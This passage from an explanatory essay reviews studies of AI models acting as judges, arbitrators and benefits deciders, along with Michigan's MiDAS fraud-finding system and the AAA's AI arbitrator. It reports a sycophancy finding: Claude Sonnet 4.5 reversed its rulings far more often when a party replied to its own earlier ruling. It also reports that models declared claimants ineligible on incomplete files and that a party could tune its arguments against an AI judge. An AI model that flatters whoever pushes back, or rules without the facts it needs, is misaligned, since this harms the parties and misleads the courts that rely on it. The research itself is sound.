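GPT-5's perfect score also calls for caution. All the trials concerned versions of a single dispute. Drafts of the judges' experiment had been public since 2021, so GPT-5's training data may have included a discussion of it. The score also depends on the researchers' view of the correct answer. That answer is hardly open to argument in Wyoming, but in South Dakota the judge has to weigh one connection against another, and a judge who weighed them differently from the researchers has not clearly made a mistake.

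Even so, the models improved quickly. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, and GPT-5, released within a few months of it, scored 100%. On a question like this one, with agreed facts and a settled rule, a court would struggle to argue that its judges are more accurate than a current model.

### Mistakes or good judgment?

Posner and Saran call the judges' "apparent weakness" a strength, because a person can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally or socially bad outcome. A Washington Post column that the University of Chicago Law School excerpted is more neutral. It says the first study shows either how fallible or how wise judges are, and that these may be the same thing.

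The car accident case gives some evidence on whether the judges were using judgment or making errors. If they had departed from the law out of mercy, they should have done so more often in favour of the more sympathetic party. Klerman and Spamann varied which party that was and found no effect. The judges may have had a simpler idea of fairness, that an injured person should be paid in full whoever they are. That would explain why so many refused to apply the cap, but not why judges in South Dakota leaned towards the law of the place of the accident, which produced a cap as often as it avoided one. They more likely misread the standard or fell back on a rule that was easier to use. Some of the 48% was probably judgment, but a good part of it looks like error. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner, in a lecture on the two studies,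 also said the judges sometimes made factual or legal errors.

To find out whether judges departed from the law by mistake or on purpose, researchers could show each of those judges the correct rule and ask for a new decision. A judge who had made a mistake would usually correct it, while one who had departed on purpose would keep the ruling and could explain why.

Judges who depart from the law on purpose in real cases often don't say so. Posner calls the gap between how courts justify their decisions and how they reach them the "paradox of the official story". Language models learn from the official story because that is what judges write down, which may be why the models are so formalist. Silent departures are also hard to appeal, which is a problem for anyone who admires the practice. If a judge rules for the tenant and writes that her hospital stay justified the delay, the landlord can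 challenge that reason in a higher court. If the judge instead pretends that the tenant filed on time, the landlord has much less to challenge.

A legislature that wants mercy for people in hospital can write it into the law, for example by allowing late claims "for good cause". A formalist system then has to consider the hospital stay. This is a better answer to harsh rules than hoping that judges will quietly ignore them, though no legislature can foresee every case in which a rule will work badly. In an article reviewed by Jotwell, legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish the ideal of "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures to a set of facts, from that of "equitable justice", in which a judge exercises discretion over the individual case. They treat the law's values as open to change as courts adopt AI.

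Posner and Saran let Claude write the first draft of their blog post about the first study. Claude suggested that AI could be valuable where strict rule application is desirable and emotion might cloud judgment. Posner and Saran kept the sentence but added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases. There may be more than they think, including unemployment claims, parking fines and late tax returns, although few of these reach a federal judge.

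### "Follow the law" or "do justice"

Both studies asked models to decide as a court would. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) changed the instruction. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Each experiment used short invented cases in which a legal rule could conflict with justice in the particular case.

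The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but had little effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, which is more than Posner and Saran achieved with GPT-4o. The models were still far more rigid than people.

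The tenant's case therefore depends on an instruction written before she filed it. She loses her home if the model is told to "follow the law" and probably keeps it if the model is told to "do justice." Human judges sometimes soften a strict deadline set by a legislature, and they still look at the statute when the law tells them to be fair. These models follow the instruction almost exactly, so whoever writes it makes a choice that normally belongs to a legislature or a court. That person may well be an engineer at the company that sells the system.

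An instruction with this much effect should be public, and the body that makes the court's procedural rules should approve it. A better instruction than either short version would tell the system to apply the rule, identify any power the law gives to relax it, and describe any serious hardship the result would cause. Researchers would have to test whether models can do this, since Katz and Zamir's milder prompts only partly worked.

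Telling a model to "do justice" is also risky in criminal trials. If models treat rules of evidence as they treated the rules in these experiments, a model with that instruction might convict Owen based on the message the judge excluded, and might also disregard the burden of proof.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. This is mostly an advantage, because similar tenants should get similar rulings. But suppose 100 tenants miss the deadline for good reasons, and human judges reject 70 of them and let 30 proceed. That is unfair to the 70, but an appeal court can see from the conflicting rulings that the deadline is causing trouble. If a single model rejects all 100, the court has no conflicting rulings to notice, even if the model has misread the statute in every case.

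Different models can still disagree sharply. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five AI systems on the classic question of whether a business should break a contract when it has found a more profitable deal and can fully compensate the other side. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The systems were advising a party and not judging a case, but a court that bought one of them would also be choosing a view of contract law.

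Newer models do better at weighing circumstances when the law calls for it. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on half of them. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: the one the court had given, one that applied the statute whatever the circumstances, and one that relied on the story of the case without proper legal support. The researchers recorded which judgment each model's outcome most resembled.

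| Model | The court's judgment | Rigid application of the statute | Unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The first four models, all commercial, were rigid in 39 of their 53 errors. The formalism that Posner and Saran found therefore persists, but it now affects fewer than one case in ten. The three smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, mostly erred in the opposite direction. A court that chose one of them to keep its files on its own computers would face a different problem from a court that used GPT-5.6.

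The test treated the courts' decisions as the correct answers, but courts can be wrong. The cases also had publicly released recordings. The researchers changed the names and hid the outcomes, but a model could still have recognised a well-known case.

### When the better advocate wins

Party-led trials rely on the parties' arguments to bring out the better answer, so a good argument must be able to change the judge's mind. But if the judge simply sides with whoever argues better, the result depends on who could afford the better lawyer.

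In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far language models lean towards the better advocate. They took 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had disagreed in every case, which suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably go either way. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, half for each side. Twenty other set-ups, some of them the same models with more or less time to reason, acted as judges. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

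Because the advocates argued for either side at random, the merits of the cases should cancel out. If a judge paid no attention to the quality of the argument, each advocate would win about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from half as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. It can't be higher than 0.5, which would mean that one advocate always won.

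Every judge favored the stronger advocates to some extent. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest and GPT-4o the weakest.

A judge with a low figure might be deciding independently, or might be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to find out which. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had each judge decide the case without any argument, then gave it only an argument for the opposite result.

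| Judge | Win rate of the strongest advocate against the weakest | Swapping the order changed the winner | A one-sided argument changed the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(These are the results when the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. For the last two tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had withdrawn.)

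GPT-5-nano was not an independent judge, although the table's first column alone makes it look like the most independent one. The other two columns show that it changed its ruling slightly more than half the time when the order changed, and that it gave way to most one-sided arguments. The larger commercial models gave way to few of them, so their lower figures probably reflect a view of the case. All these models now have successors, and repeating the same tests on the newer models would cost little.

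Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11% of trials when it received the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. Courts already forbid judges to discuss a case privately with one side, and the sycophancy result is a good reason to apply the same ban to AI judges. Neither party should be able to reply to a draft ruling unless the other can too.

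It is only partly clear whether the AI judges rewarded better law or better writing. In one test, two copies of the same model argued against each other, and one had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content mattered, but its win rates were only 51% to 68%. The AI judges also favoured arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law over arguments about its purpose. This fits the formalism in the other studies, but GPT-5.1 relied on wording much more often than GPT-4o did, so the judges may have been responding to something else that GPT-5.1 did well.

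Human readers provided only a weak benchmark. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the AI judges were probably responding to some feature that the graduates did not value.

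The experiment had no human judge, and good lawyers win more often in human courts too, so the study does not show that an AI judge would make their advantage larger. Nor can anyone call the rulings wrong, since the cases were chosen because they had no agreed answer. But if a landlord company used the best available model in 100 close cases against tenants who used an old free one, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it could expect to win about 72 of them, compared with 50 if the advocates were equal. The better-funded side would win about 22 more cases because it had the better model.

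If the judge is an AI model that anyone can use, a party can test 1,000 versions of its argument on the model and file the one that wins most often, which no lawyer can do with a human judge. A court could make this harder by keeping its instructions to the model secret, but those instructions ought to be public. It would do better to make such testing less useful, for example by having several different models read the arguments.

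Courts could also reduce the imbalance directly by offering both sides the same advocate model, which is impossible with human lawyers, or by having a separate model look for strong points the weaker side missed. The second remedy would make the court partly responsible for finding arguments, as a Continental court is for finding facts. This would substantially change party-led procedure, but it seems a smaller loss than letting the choice of software decide close cases. Courts could also run each case in both orders, as they could with evidence, to detect a model whose decision depends on the order.

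### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges want to use language models for a narrower purpose, as evidence of what the words of a law or contract mean. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a man's insurance policy. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT, though its answer did not decide the case. In a separate opinion, he proposed that judges who look for the ordinary meaning of legal texts should consider language models as one tool among several, because the models learn from an enormous amount of everyday language.

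Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to treating a model's output as objective evidence of what the law means. They use the old example of a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park", where a judge could ask a model what percentage of the public would call a bicycle a vehicle. Researchers have compared answers of this kind with a survey of 2,800 English speakers and found a significant correlation. Other critics doubt that the models represent ordinary speakers, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what is in the training data. Pruss and Allen accept for the sake of argument that the models could predict people's answers well, but say the real problems would remain.

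One problem is that the judge still makes the important choices. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of people would call a bicycle a vehicle. The judge has to choose which model to use, word the question and decide whether 60% is enough to fine a cyclist. Critics already accuse judges of shopping for the dictionary definition that suits them. Newsom thinks models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if judges record what they asked. A record would help, but it would not show which questions a judge decided not to ask.

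More fundamentally, applying a law involves judging what it ought to cover. Nearly everyone would call an ambulance a vehicle, but hardly anyone would want to fine its driver for entering the park to reach a man with a heart attack. An accurate survey of how people use the word therefore does not settle whether the rule applies. Pruss and Allen add that the result would not be democratic even if the model reproduced public opinion perfectly, because people elect legislators to make the law and never voted for an average of what internet users have written.

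Their argument is stronger against calling the model's answer objective than against using the answer at all, because a judge who relies on a private sense of what "landscaping" means has even less evidence for it. If ten models and a survey all indicated that people do not call a trampoline landscaping, a judge who disagreed would at least owe the parties an explanation.

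## Deciding without enough facts: AI and unemployment claims in Colorado

From October 2013 to August 2015, a Michigan computer system called MiDAS decided whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

The judges and models in the car accident experiment received all the facts they needed, but MiDAS often had only two conflicting figures, and nobody had found out why they differed.

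### How a missing reply became fraud

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and describes a program that followed fixed rules written by the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported, and if the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days to answer on paper. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had lied. Some answers also triggered a fraud finding, even when the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The program could not assess intention, which separates fraud from error.

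A missing reply is very weak evidence of a lie. Suppose 10% of flagged claimants lied, and that 70% of the liars and 60% of the honest claimants ignore the questionnaire. Silence then raises the chance that a claimant lied from 10% to 11.5%.

Some of the mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter and claimants reported them by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. If a woman earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, the agency would count her $6,000 as about $462 a week for the whole quarter. She would appear to have hidden wages in the seven weeks when she earned nothing.

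The claimant then had to disprove the fraud. A finding became final unless she challenged it within 30 days, and the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. It collected the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and a year later it found that she had committed fraud because she had not replied. It told her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, since she was no longer claiming. Deleting them was careless, but it is almost no evidence of whether she had lied to get benefits in 2013.

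### How Michigan undid the findings

According to a 2021 ruling in Cahoo's case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, agency lawyer Stephen Geskey said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the U.S. Department of Labor told the agency that every fraud finding requires a complete investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations, and that automated systems are not allowed to make these findings. The agency replied that it could find no such limit in the regulations.

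To settle a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, Michigan suspended collection and reviewed the old findings. The state also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. MIRS News Service (2017) reports that by August 2017 the agency had reviewed 40,195 cases decided by MiDAS alone and had reversed 85% of them. Refunds for all the reviewed cases came to $20.8 million.

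Staff involvement had not made the fraud findings reliable. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 cases it had reviewed so far in which staff had played some part. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same rules as the computer.

In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, without weekly figures. The agency now reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied those figures, and employers often did not. Some of the people cleared this way had probably worked while claiming, so a reversal, like an acquittal, does not show that the person was honest. But the agency should have had to prove fraud from the start.

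Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair procedure. Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. But the State of Michigan (2022) explained that, under an earlier ruling in the case, only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could share in it.

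In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 ruling published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court held that two supervising officials were immune from the claim brought by Cahoo and three others. It reasoned that all four claimants had received notices and could have used several levels of appeal before they lost any money, and that no earlier case clearly made this procedure unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

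Appeals were a poor safeguard, partly because they could not protect people who did not know they had been accused. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The computer's quick findings had moved the delay to a later stage. According to Michigan Public (2016), the state auditor concluded that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal and that many people had never received notice of the accusation.

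### Two hundred and fifty questions from Colorado

Unlike MiDAS, a language model can read a claimant's explanation. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models detect when a fact they need is missing. The researchers, from Stanford University, worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them its training materials for the officials who decide claims. These materials list the facts an official must establish for each kind of claim and explain when to ask for more information.

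The researchers wrote 250 questions about common situations, such as resignation and dismissal for misconduct. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four necessary facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". The rest contained every fact needed for an answer, usually "eligible" or "ineligible". Four AI systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and Google's document tool NotebookLM) received the relevant statutes, regulations and official guidance with each question.

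| System | Basic prompt, facts complete | Basic prompt, facts missing | Detailed prompt, facts complete | Detailed prompt, facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the basic prompt, the systems correctly answered an average of 15% of the questions with missing facts. They did worst when only one fact was missing, because such a case looks nearly complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

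The 15% is partly due to the wording of the prompt, which asked for a "clear determination" without mentioning that "inconclusive" was an acceptable answer. The detailed prompt told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, and their scores on those questions rose sharply. The low figure is still a fair warning to a busy official who types a simple question and expects the system to point out missing information.

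With the detailed prompt, GPT 5.2 improved on incomplete cases, recognising 90% of them, but its score on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Claimants with complete files would more often have waited for an answer that the system could already have given.

### Listing the gaps before deciding

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), divides the work among several prompts to the same model:

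1. The system retrieves the passages of law and guidance that apply to the claim, word for word.
2. One prompt turns them into a checklist of what the law requires and what the official should consider, without assessing the claim.
3. A second prompt compares each item with the facts. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the relevant words, or marks it as unaddressed and judges whether the gap matters. If the claimant and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, that counts as a gap too.
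4. A third prompt reviews this work as a supervisor would, and can overrule it.
5. If no important gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names the facts that someone needs to find.

In the paper's notation, *R* is the requirements, *F* the facts in the file, and *G* the requirements that *F* does not satisfy. The system may decide only when *G* is empty. A fact in the file counts as true unless another fact contradicts it, and a missing fact favours neither side.

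In one of the paper's examples, a worker resigned within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer blamed its budget, and the usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. Under Colorado law, officials must decide whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The file shows that the cut was 29% and put the worker's pay $7 below the local range. But under the guidance, officials should also consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay and whether colleagues in the same position accepted the cut, and the file has no information on either. It also doesn't record an objection, though a supervisor might infer one from the quick resignation. Under a strict reading of SPEC's rules, the answer is "inconclusive", with a short list of questions for the employer and the worker.

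SPEC ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. With the basic prompt, the same model had scored 84% on complete cases and 8% on incomplete ones, so most of the gain came from the procedure rather than a better model. When the researchers merged the second and third prompts, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70%. Evidently, a separate review catches gaps that the model misses when it checks its own work in the same step.

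The researchers also tried five established prompting methods on GPT 5.2, such as telling it to reason step by step or having several copies debate. With these methods, the model deferred too rarely, recognising only 49% to 64% of the incomplete cases. When the researchers added an instruction to look for gaps, recognition rose to between 84% and 96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74%. The paper does not establish why, but a likely explanation is that official guidance lists many considerations that matter only in some claims, and a model told to look for gaps will find one wherever the file does not mention them. SPEC has a separate step for dismissing gaps that could not change the result.

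The test has several limits. The researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, whereas real files contain vague statements and contradictory accounts. They told the models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, but officials have to check both. The questions concern one state, the team that designed the method also designed the test, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

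Overall accuracy is also a doubtful way to compare these systems. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human officials sought more facts in 87% of claims, and they infer that SPEC's advantage would probably be even greater in practice. That is true of its advantage over the basic prompts, but not over the detailed prompt. If 87% of claims were incomplete, GPT 5.2 with the detailed prompt would score about 87% overall and SPEC 89%, compared with 80% and 89% in the test. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every claim would also score 87%, but no claimant would be paid. An agency should therefore look separately at the scores for complete and incomplete claims, and at how long claimants wait.

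### Conflicting evidence and incomplete records

A file can also contain all the available evidence and still not settle the matter, because the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked language models to check claims against evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting, or not enough evidence. One prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, gave three examples and told the models not to force such cases into a simple answer. With this prompt, four recent models still picked one side on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, they did so on 59% to 64%.

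The models could often recognize the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu later asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Listing the evidence for each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four models, but it corrected only about half of the mistakes. It also led the strongest model to call one-sided evidence conflicting, much the same trade-off as in Colorado. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

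Conflicting evidence needs a different remedy from missing evidence. An official who is missing a fact can ask for it. But if an employer says a worker swore at a customer, the worker denies it and nobody else was there, further enquiries may produce no new evidence.

Models can also overlook good evidence because an official-looking record omits it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested this with internet technical standards, which newer versions regularly replace. Models had to check answers that cited an outdated standard. They could see the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new versions, which were usually enough for a careful reader to tell that the new one had replaced the old. In other runs, the same models also received a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted the relevant entry, so the record listed the old standard as still in force.

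| Model | Errors caught from the texts alone (of 24) | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost catches. A warning that the record was incomplete restored them for three of the models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly objected to eight of 48 standards that were still in force, up from none before the warning.

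The experiment used technical standards rather than benefit claims, and this part of it covered only 24 deleted entries. But agencies keep similar records. In 7.5% of the Michigan reversals described above, the agency had received relevant information after its decision and did not consider it. A model given such a file with "no reply recorded" at the top might likewise overlook the claimant's letter further down. SPEC does not remove this risk, because its checklist is only as current as the guidance it retrieves. An agency could test for this by deleting entries from its own records and checking whether the system still finds the evidence in the documents.

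### When to wait and when to decide

An agency can ask for a missing fact and decide later. A court can sometimes adjourn, but it must eventually rule, using the burden of proof to settle whatever the evidence leaves open. An adviser to a benefits office can therefore properly answer "inconclusive" during an enquiry, but a judge cannot do so at the end of a trial.

Waiting for a missing fact makes decisions more accurate if someone can get the fact in a reasonable time and it could change the result. Suppose 100 people resign after pay cuts like the one in the example, and 60 of them qualify for benefits. An agency that refuses them all makes 60 mistakes, and one that pays them all makes 40. Suppose the agency first asks the employers whether they cut everyone's pay, and 80 reply within two weeks with an answer that settles the claim. It can then decide those 80 claims correctly. About 12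 of the other 20 claimants qualify, so paying all 20 leaves about eight mistakes instead of 40. Waiting another two months might resolve a few more claims, but those 12 people would go without benefits they are entitled to during that time.

The calculation assumes that employers who stay silent are like those who reply. They may not be, because American employers usually pay higher insurance contributions when their former workers claim benefits. If silence led to a refusal of benefits, an employer with an awkward answer would have a good reason not to reply. Paying benefits when employers stay silent would instead give them a reason to answer.

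Many American states require the employer to prove misconduct but require a worker who resigned to show a good reason for leaving. The second rule makes sense for facts the worker knows, such as whether she objected to the cut. It is unfair when the missing fact is in the employer's payroll records, just as it was unfair to make sub-postmasters explain faults in Horizon when the Post Office held the records. An agency that wants accurate decisions should make the party who can easily supply a fact bear the consequences of withholding it.

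Deferring a decision amounts to denying the claim when the claimant goes unpaid and nobody has to finish the enquiry. Michigan's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, according to a state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, and it had made no payment in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may well have been fraudulent, since criminals targeted unemployment schemes heavily during the pandemic. But an honest claimant among them went without money just as if the agency had refused the claim, and had no decision to appeal. MiDAS at least issued a finding that people could challenge if they learned of it.

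It is even worse if the agency collects money before the question is settled. On the facts the Michigan Supreme Court assumed to be true, Grant Bauserman challenged his fraud finding in time, and the hearings office sent the case back to Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before reviewing the information he had submitted. In September it declared its finding "null and void", and it later returned the money. During those months the agency treated the case as decided when collecting the debt, even though it still treated its finding as open to review.

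A system like SPEC could prevent much of this if, for each missing fact, it also listed who can supply it, the deadline, and the result the law requires if nothing arrives. Once the parties have finished presenting evidence, a court could use the same list and count each remaining gap against the party who had to prove that fact. The legislature or the agency would have to set the default results in advance, because otherwise the model's output would determine who bears the burden of proof.

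For the worker whose pay fell to $25, the agency might ask the employer whether it had cut everyone's pay and give the employer ten days to answer. The agency might ask the worker at the same time whether she had objected. If she says she had and the employer does not reply, the agency would pay her on the eleventh day, though the employer could still appeal.

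## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator and who has the last word

On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation founded in 1926, began offering arbitration in which an AI system drafts the decision. In arbitration, two parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court, and courts will then enforce the result, called an award. At launch, the AAA limited the service to two-party construction disputes with no hearing or live witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

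### From claim to signed award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set out the procedure:

1. The claimant describes the dispute, names the sum claimed and pays $2,500. The other side has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and any existing agreement to use AAA arbitration sends the case to the ordinary procedure.
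2. The parties take turns to submit arguments, documents and legal authorities, with 10 business days for each step.
3. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties comment on the summaries.
4. The system picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects that the arbitrator is biased, the AAA removes that person and the system picks another.
5. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs.

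Without a counterclaim or extensions, this takes at most nine weeks plus the time for comments. The award is due five business days after the comments close. The $2,500 covers the arbitrator's pay and the AAA's costs. If $1,500 of it went to an arbitrator who normally charges $500 an hour, it would pay for three hours of work, which is not long to read both sides' documents and check a draft against them.

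Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, but the association's web page for customers, *AI Arbitrator*, states that the tool does not decide cases on its own. According to the same page, the parties never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They therefore can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

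### A sound award on an incomplete record

Suppose a roofer, Lena, claims $60,000 from a building contractor for extra work on a roof. The contract lets the contractor's site manager order extra work in writing, and he did so in a text message to Lena's foreman. The foreman has since left and taken his phone. Lena submits her invoice and photographs of the finished roof, and the contractor replies that nobody ordered the work. Lena has the burden of proof, so a careful arbitrator would reject her claim even though the contractor owes her the money.

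The AI system would probably reject it too. Both the system and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit, and the procedure has no step for either to request a missing document, so the foreman's phone will stay out of the case unless Lena thinks of it. The goal is therefore a sound award based on the record, not an independent account of what happened on the building site.

The system's training also influences its draft awards. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. One of the association's executives said the aim was to "emulate human judgment". A system that imitates past arbitrators is partly forecasting their decisions, so if they have regularly let contractors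 deduct too much for delays, its drafts will allow the same excess. The human reviewer, who comes from the AAA's own roster, may see nothing wrong with it. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, says such training could also work against new legal arguments, which are absent from the old awards.

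Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) points out that limiting the service to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. This is only partly reassuring, because people also lie and make mistakes in documents, and computer records such as the Horizon printouts can be wrong. A documents-only procedure also removes the chance to question people about the documents, such as the site manager who could say whether he sent a text.

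### Use and results up to December 2026

The service still covered only construction disputes in May 2026, and the AAA has since opened it to commercial cases decided on documents. The AAA also sells a "Resolution Simulator", announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), which applies the same reasoning to one party's submissions and produces a non-binding simulated decision. This could help Lena find out before filing that she needs the text message, but it also lets well-funded parties rehearse their arguments on the AI.

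The AAA reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster than usual and cost at least 35% less. Six weeks after the launch, Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler wrote in Law360 (2025) that the AAA expected almost the same savings. The AAA doesn't give the number of cases alongside its results. It also doesn't report how often the human arbitrators changed the outcome in the draft, which is the figure that matters most here. Even that figure wouldn't show which awards were right. To check that, the AAA could give a sample of files to a second arbitrator who never sees the draft and compare the outcomes.

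### Why a wrong award usually stands

Suppose the foreman finds the text message a month after the award. Under the AAA's rules, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors in an award, and only if a party asks within 10 business days.

A court can do little more. The Federal Arbitration Act, the main US statute on the subject, lets a judge set aside an award if there was corruption, fraud, evident bias, or serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. A judge may also correct an obvious miscalculation. Neither a mistaken finding of fact nor new evidence is a ground for setting aside an award. If the contractor knew about the text and lied, Lena could allege fraud, but she would have to explain why she could not have discovered it earlier. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008),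 the Supreme Court held that the parties can't add grounds by contract, so even if two companies agree that a judge should correct factual errors, the judge can't do so under the Act.

*Major League Baseball Players Association v. Garvey* (2001) shows how far this goes. Steve Garvey, a retired player, said that collusion between team owners had cost him a contract extension. He produced a letter in which the former president of his team admitted it. The arbitrator did not believe the letter, because the same man had earlier denied any collusion, although other arbitrators had already found those denials false. An appeals court called this irrational. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that even "silly" fact-finding is no reason to refuse to enforce an award. (The case arose under labour law, but courts take much the same approach under the Arbitration Act.)

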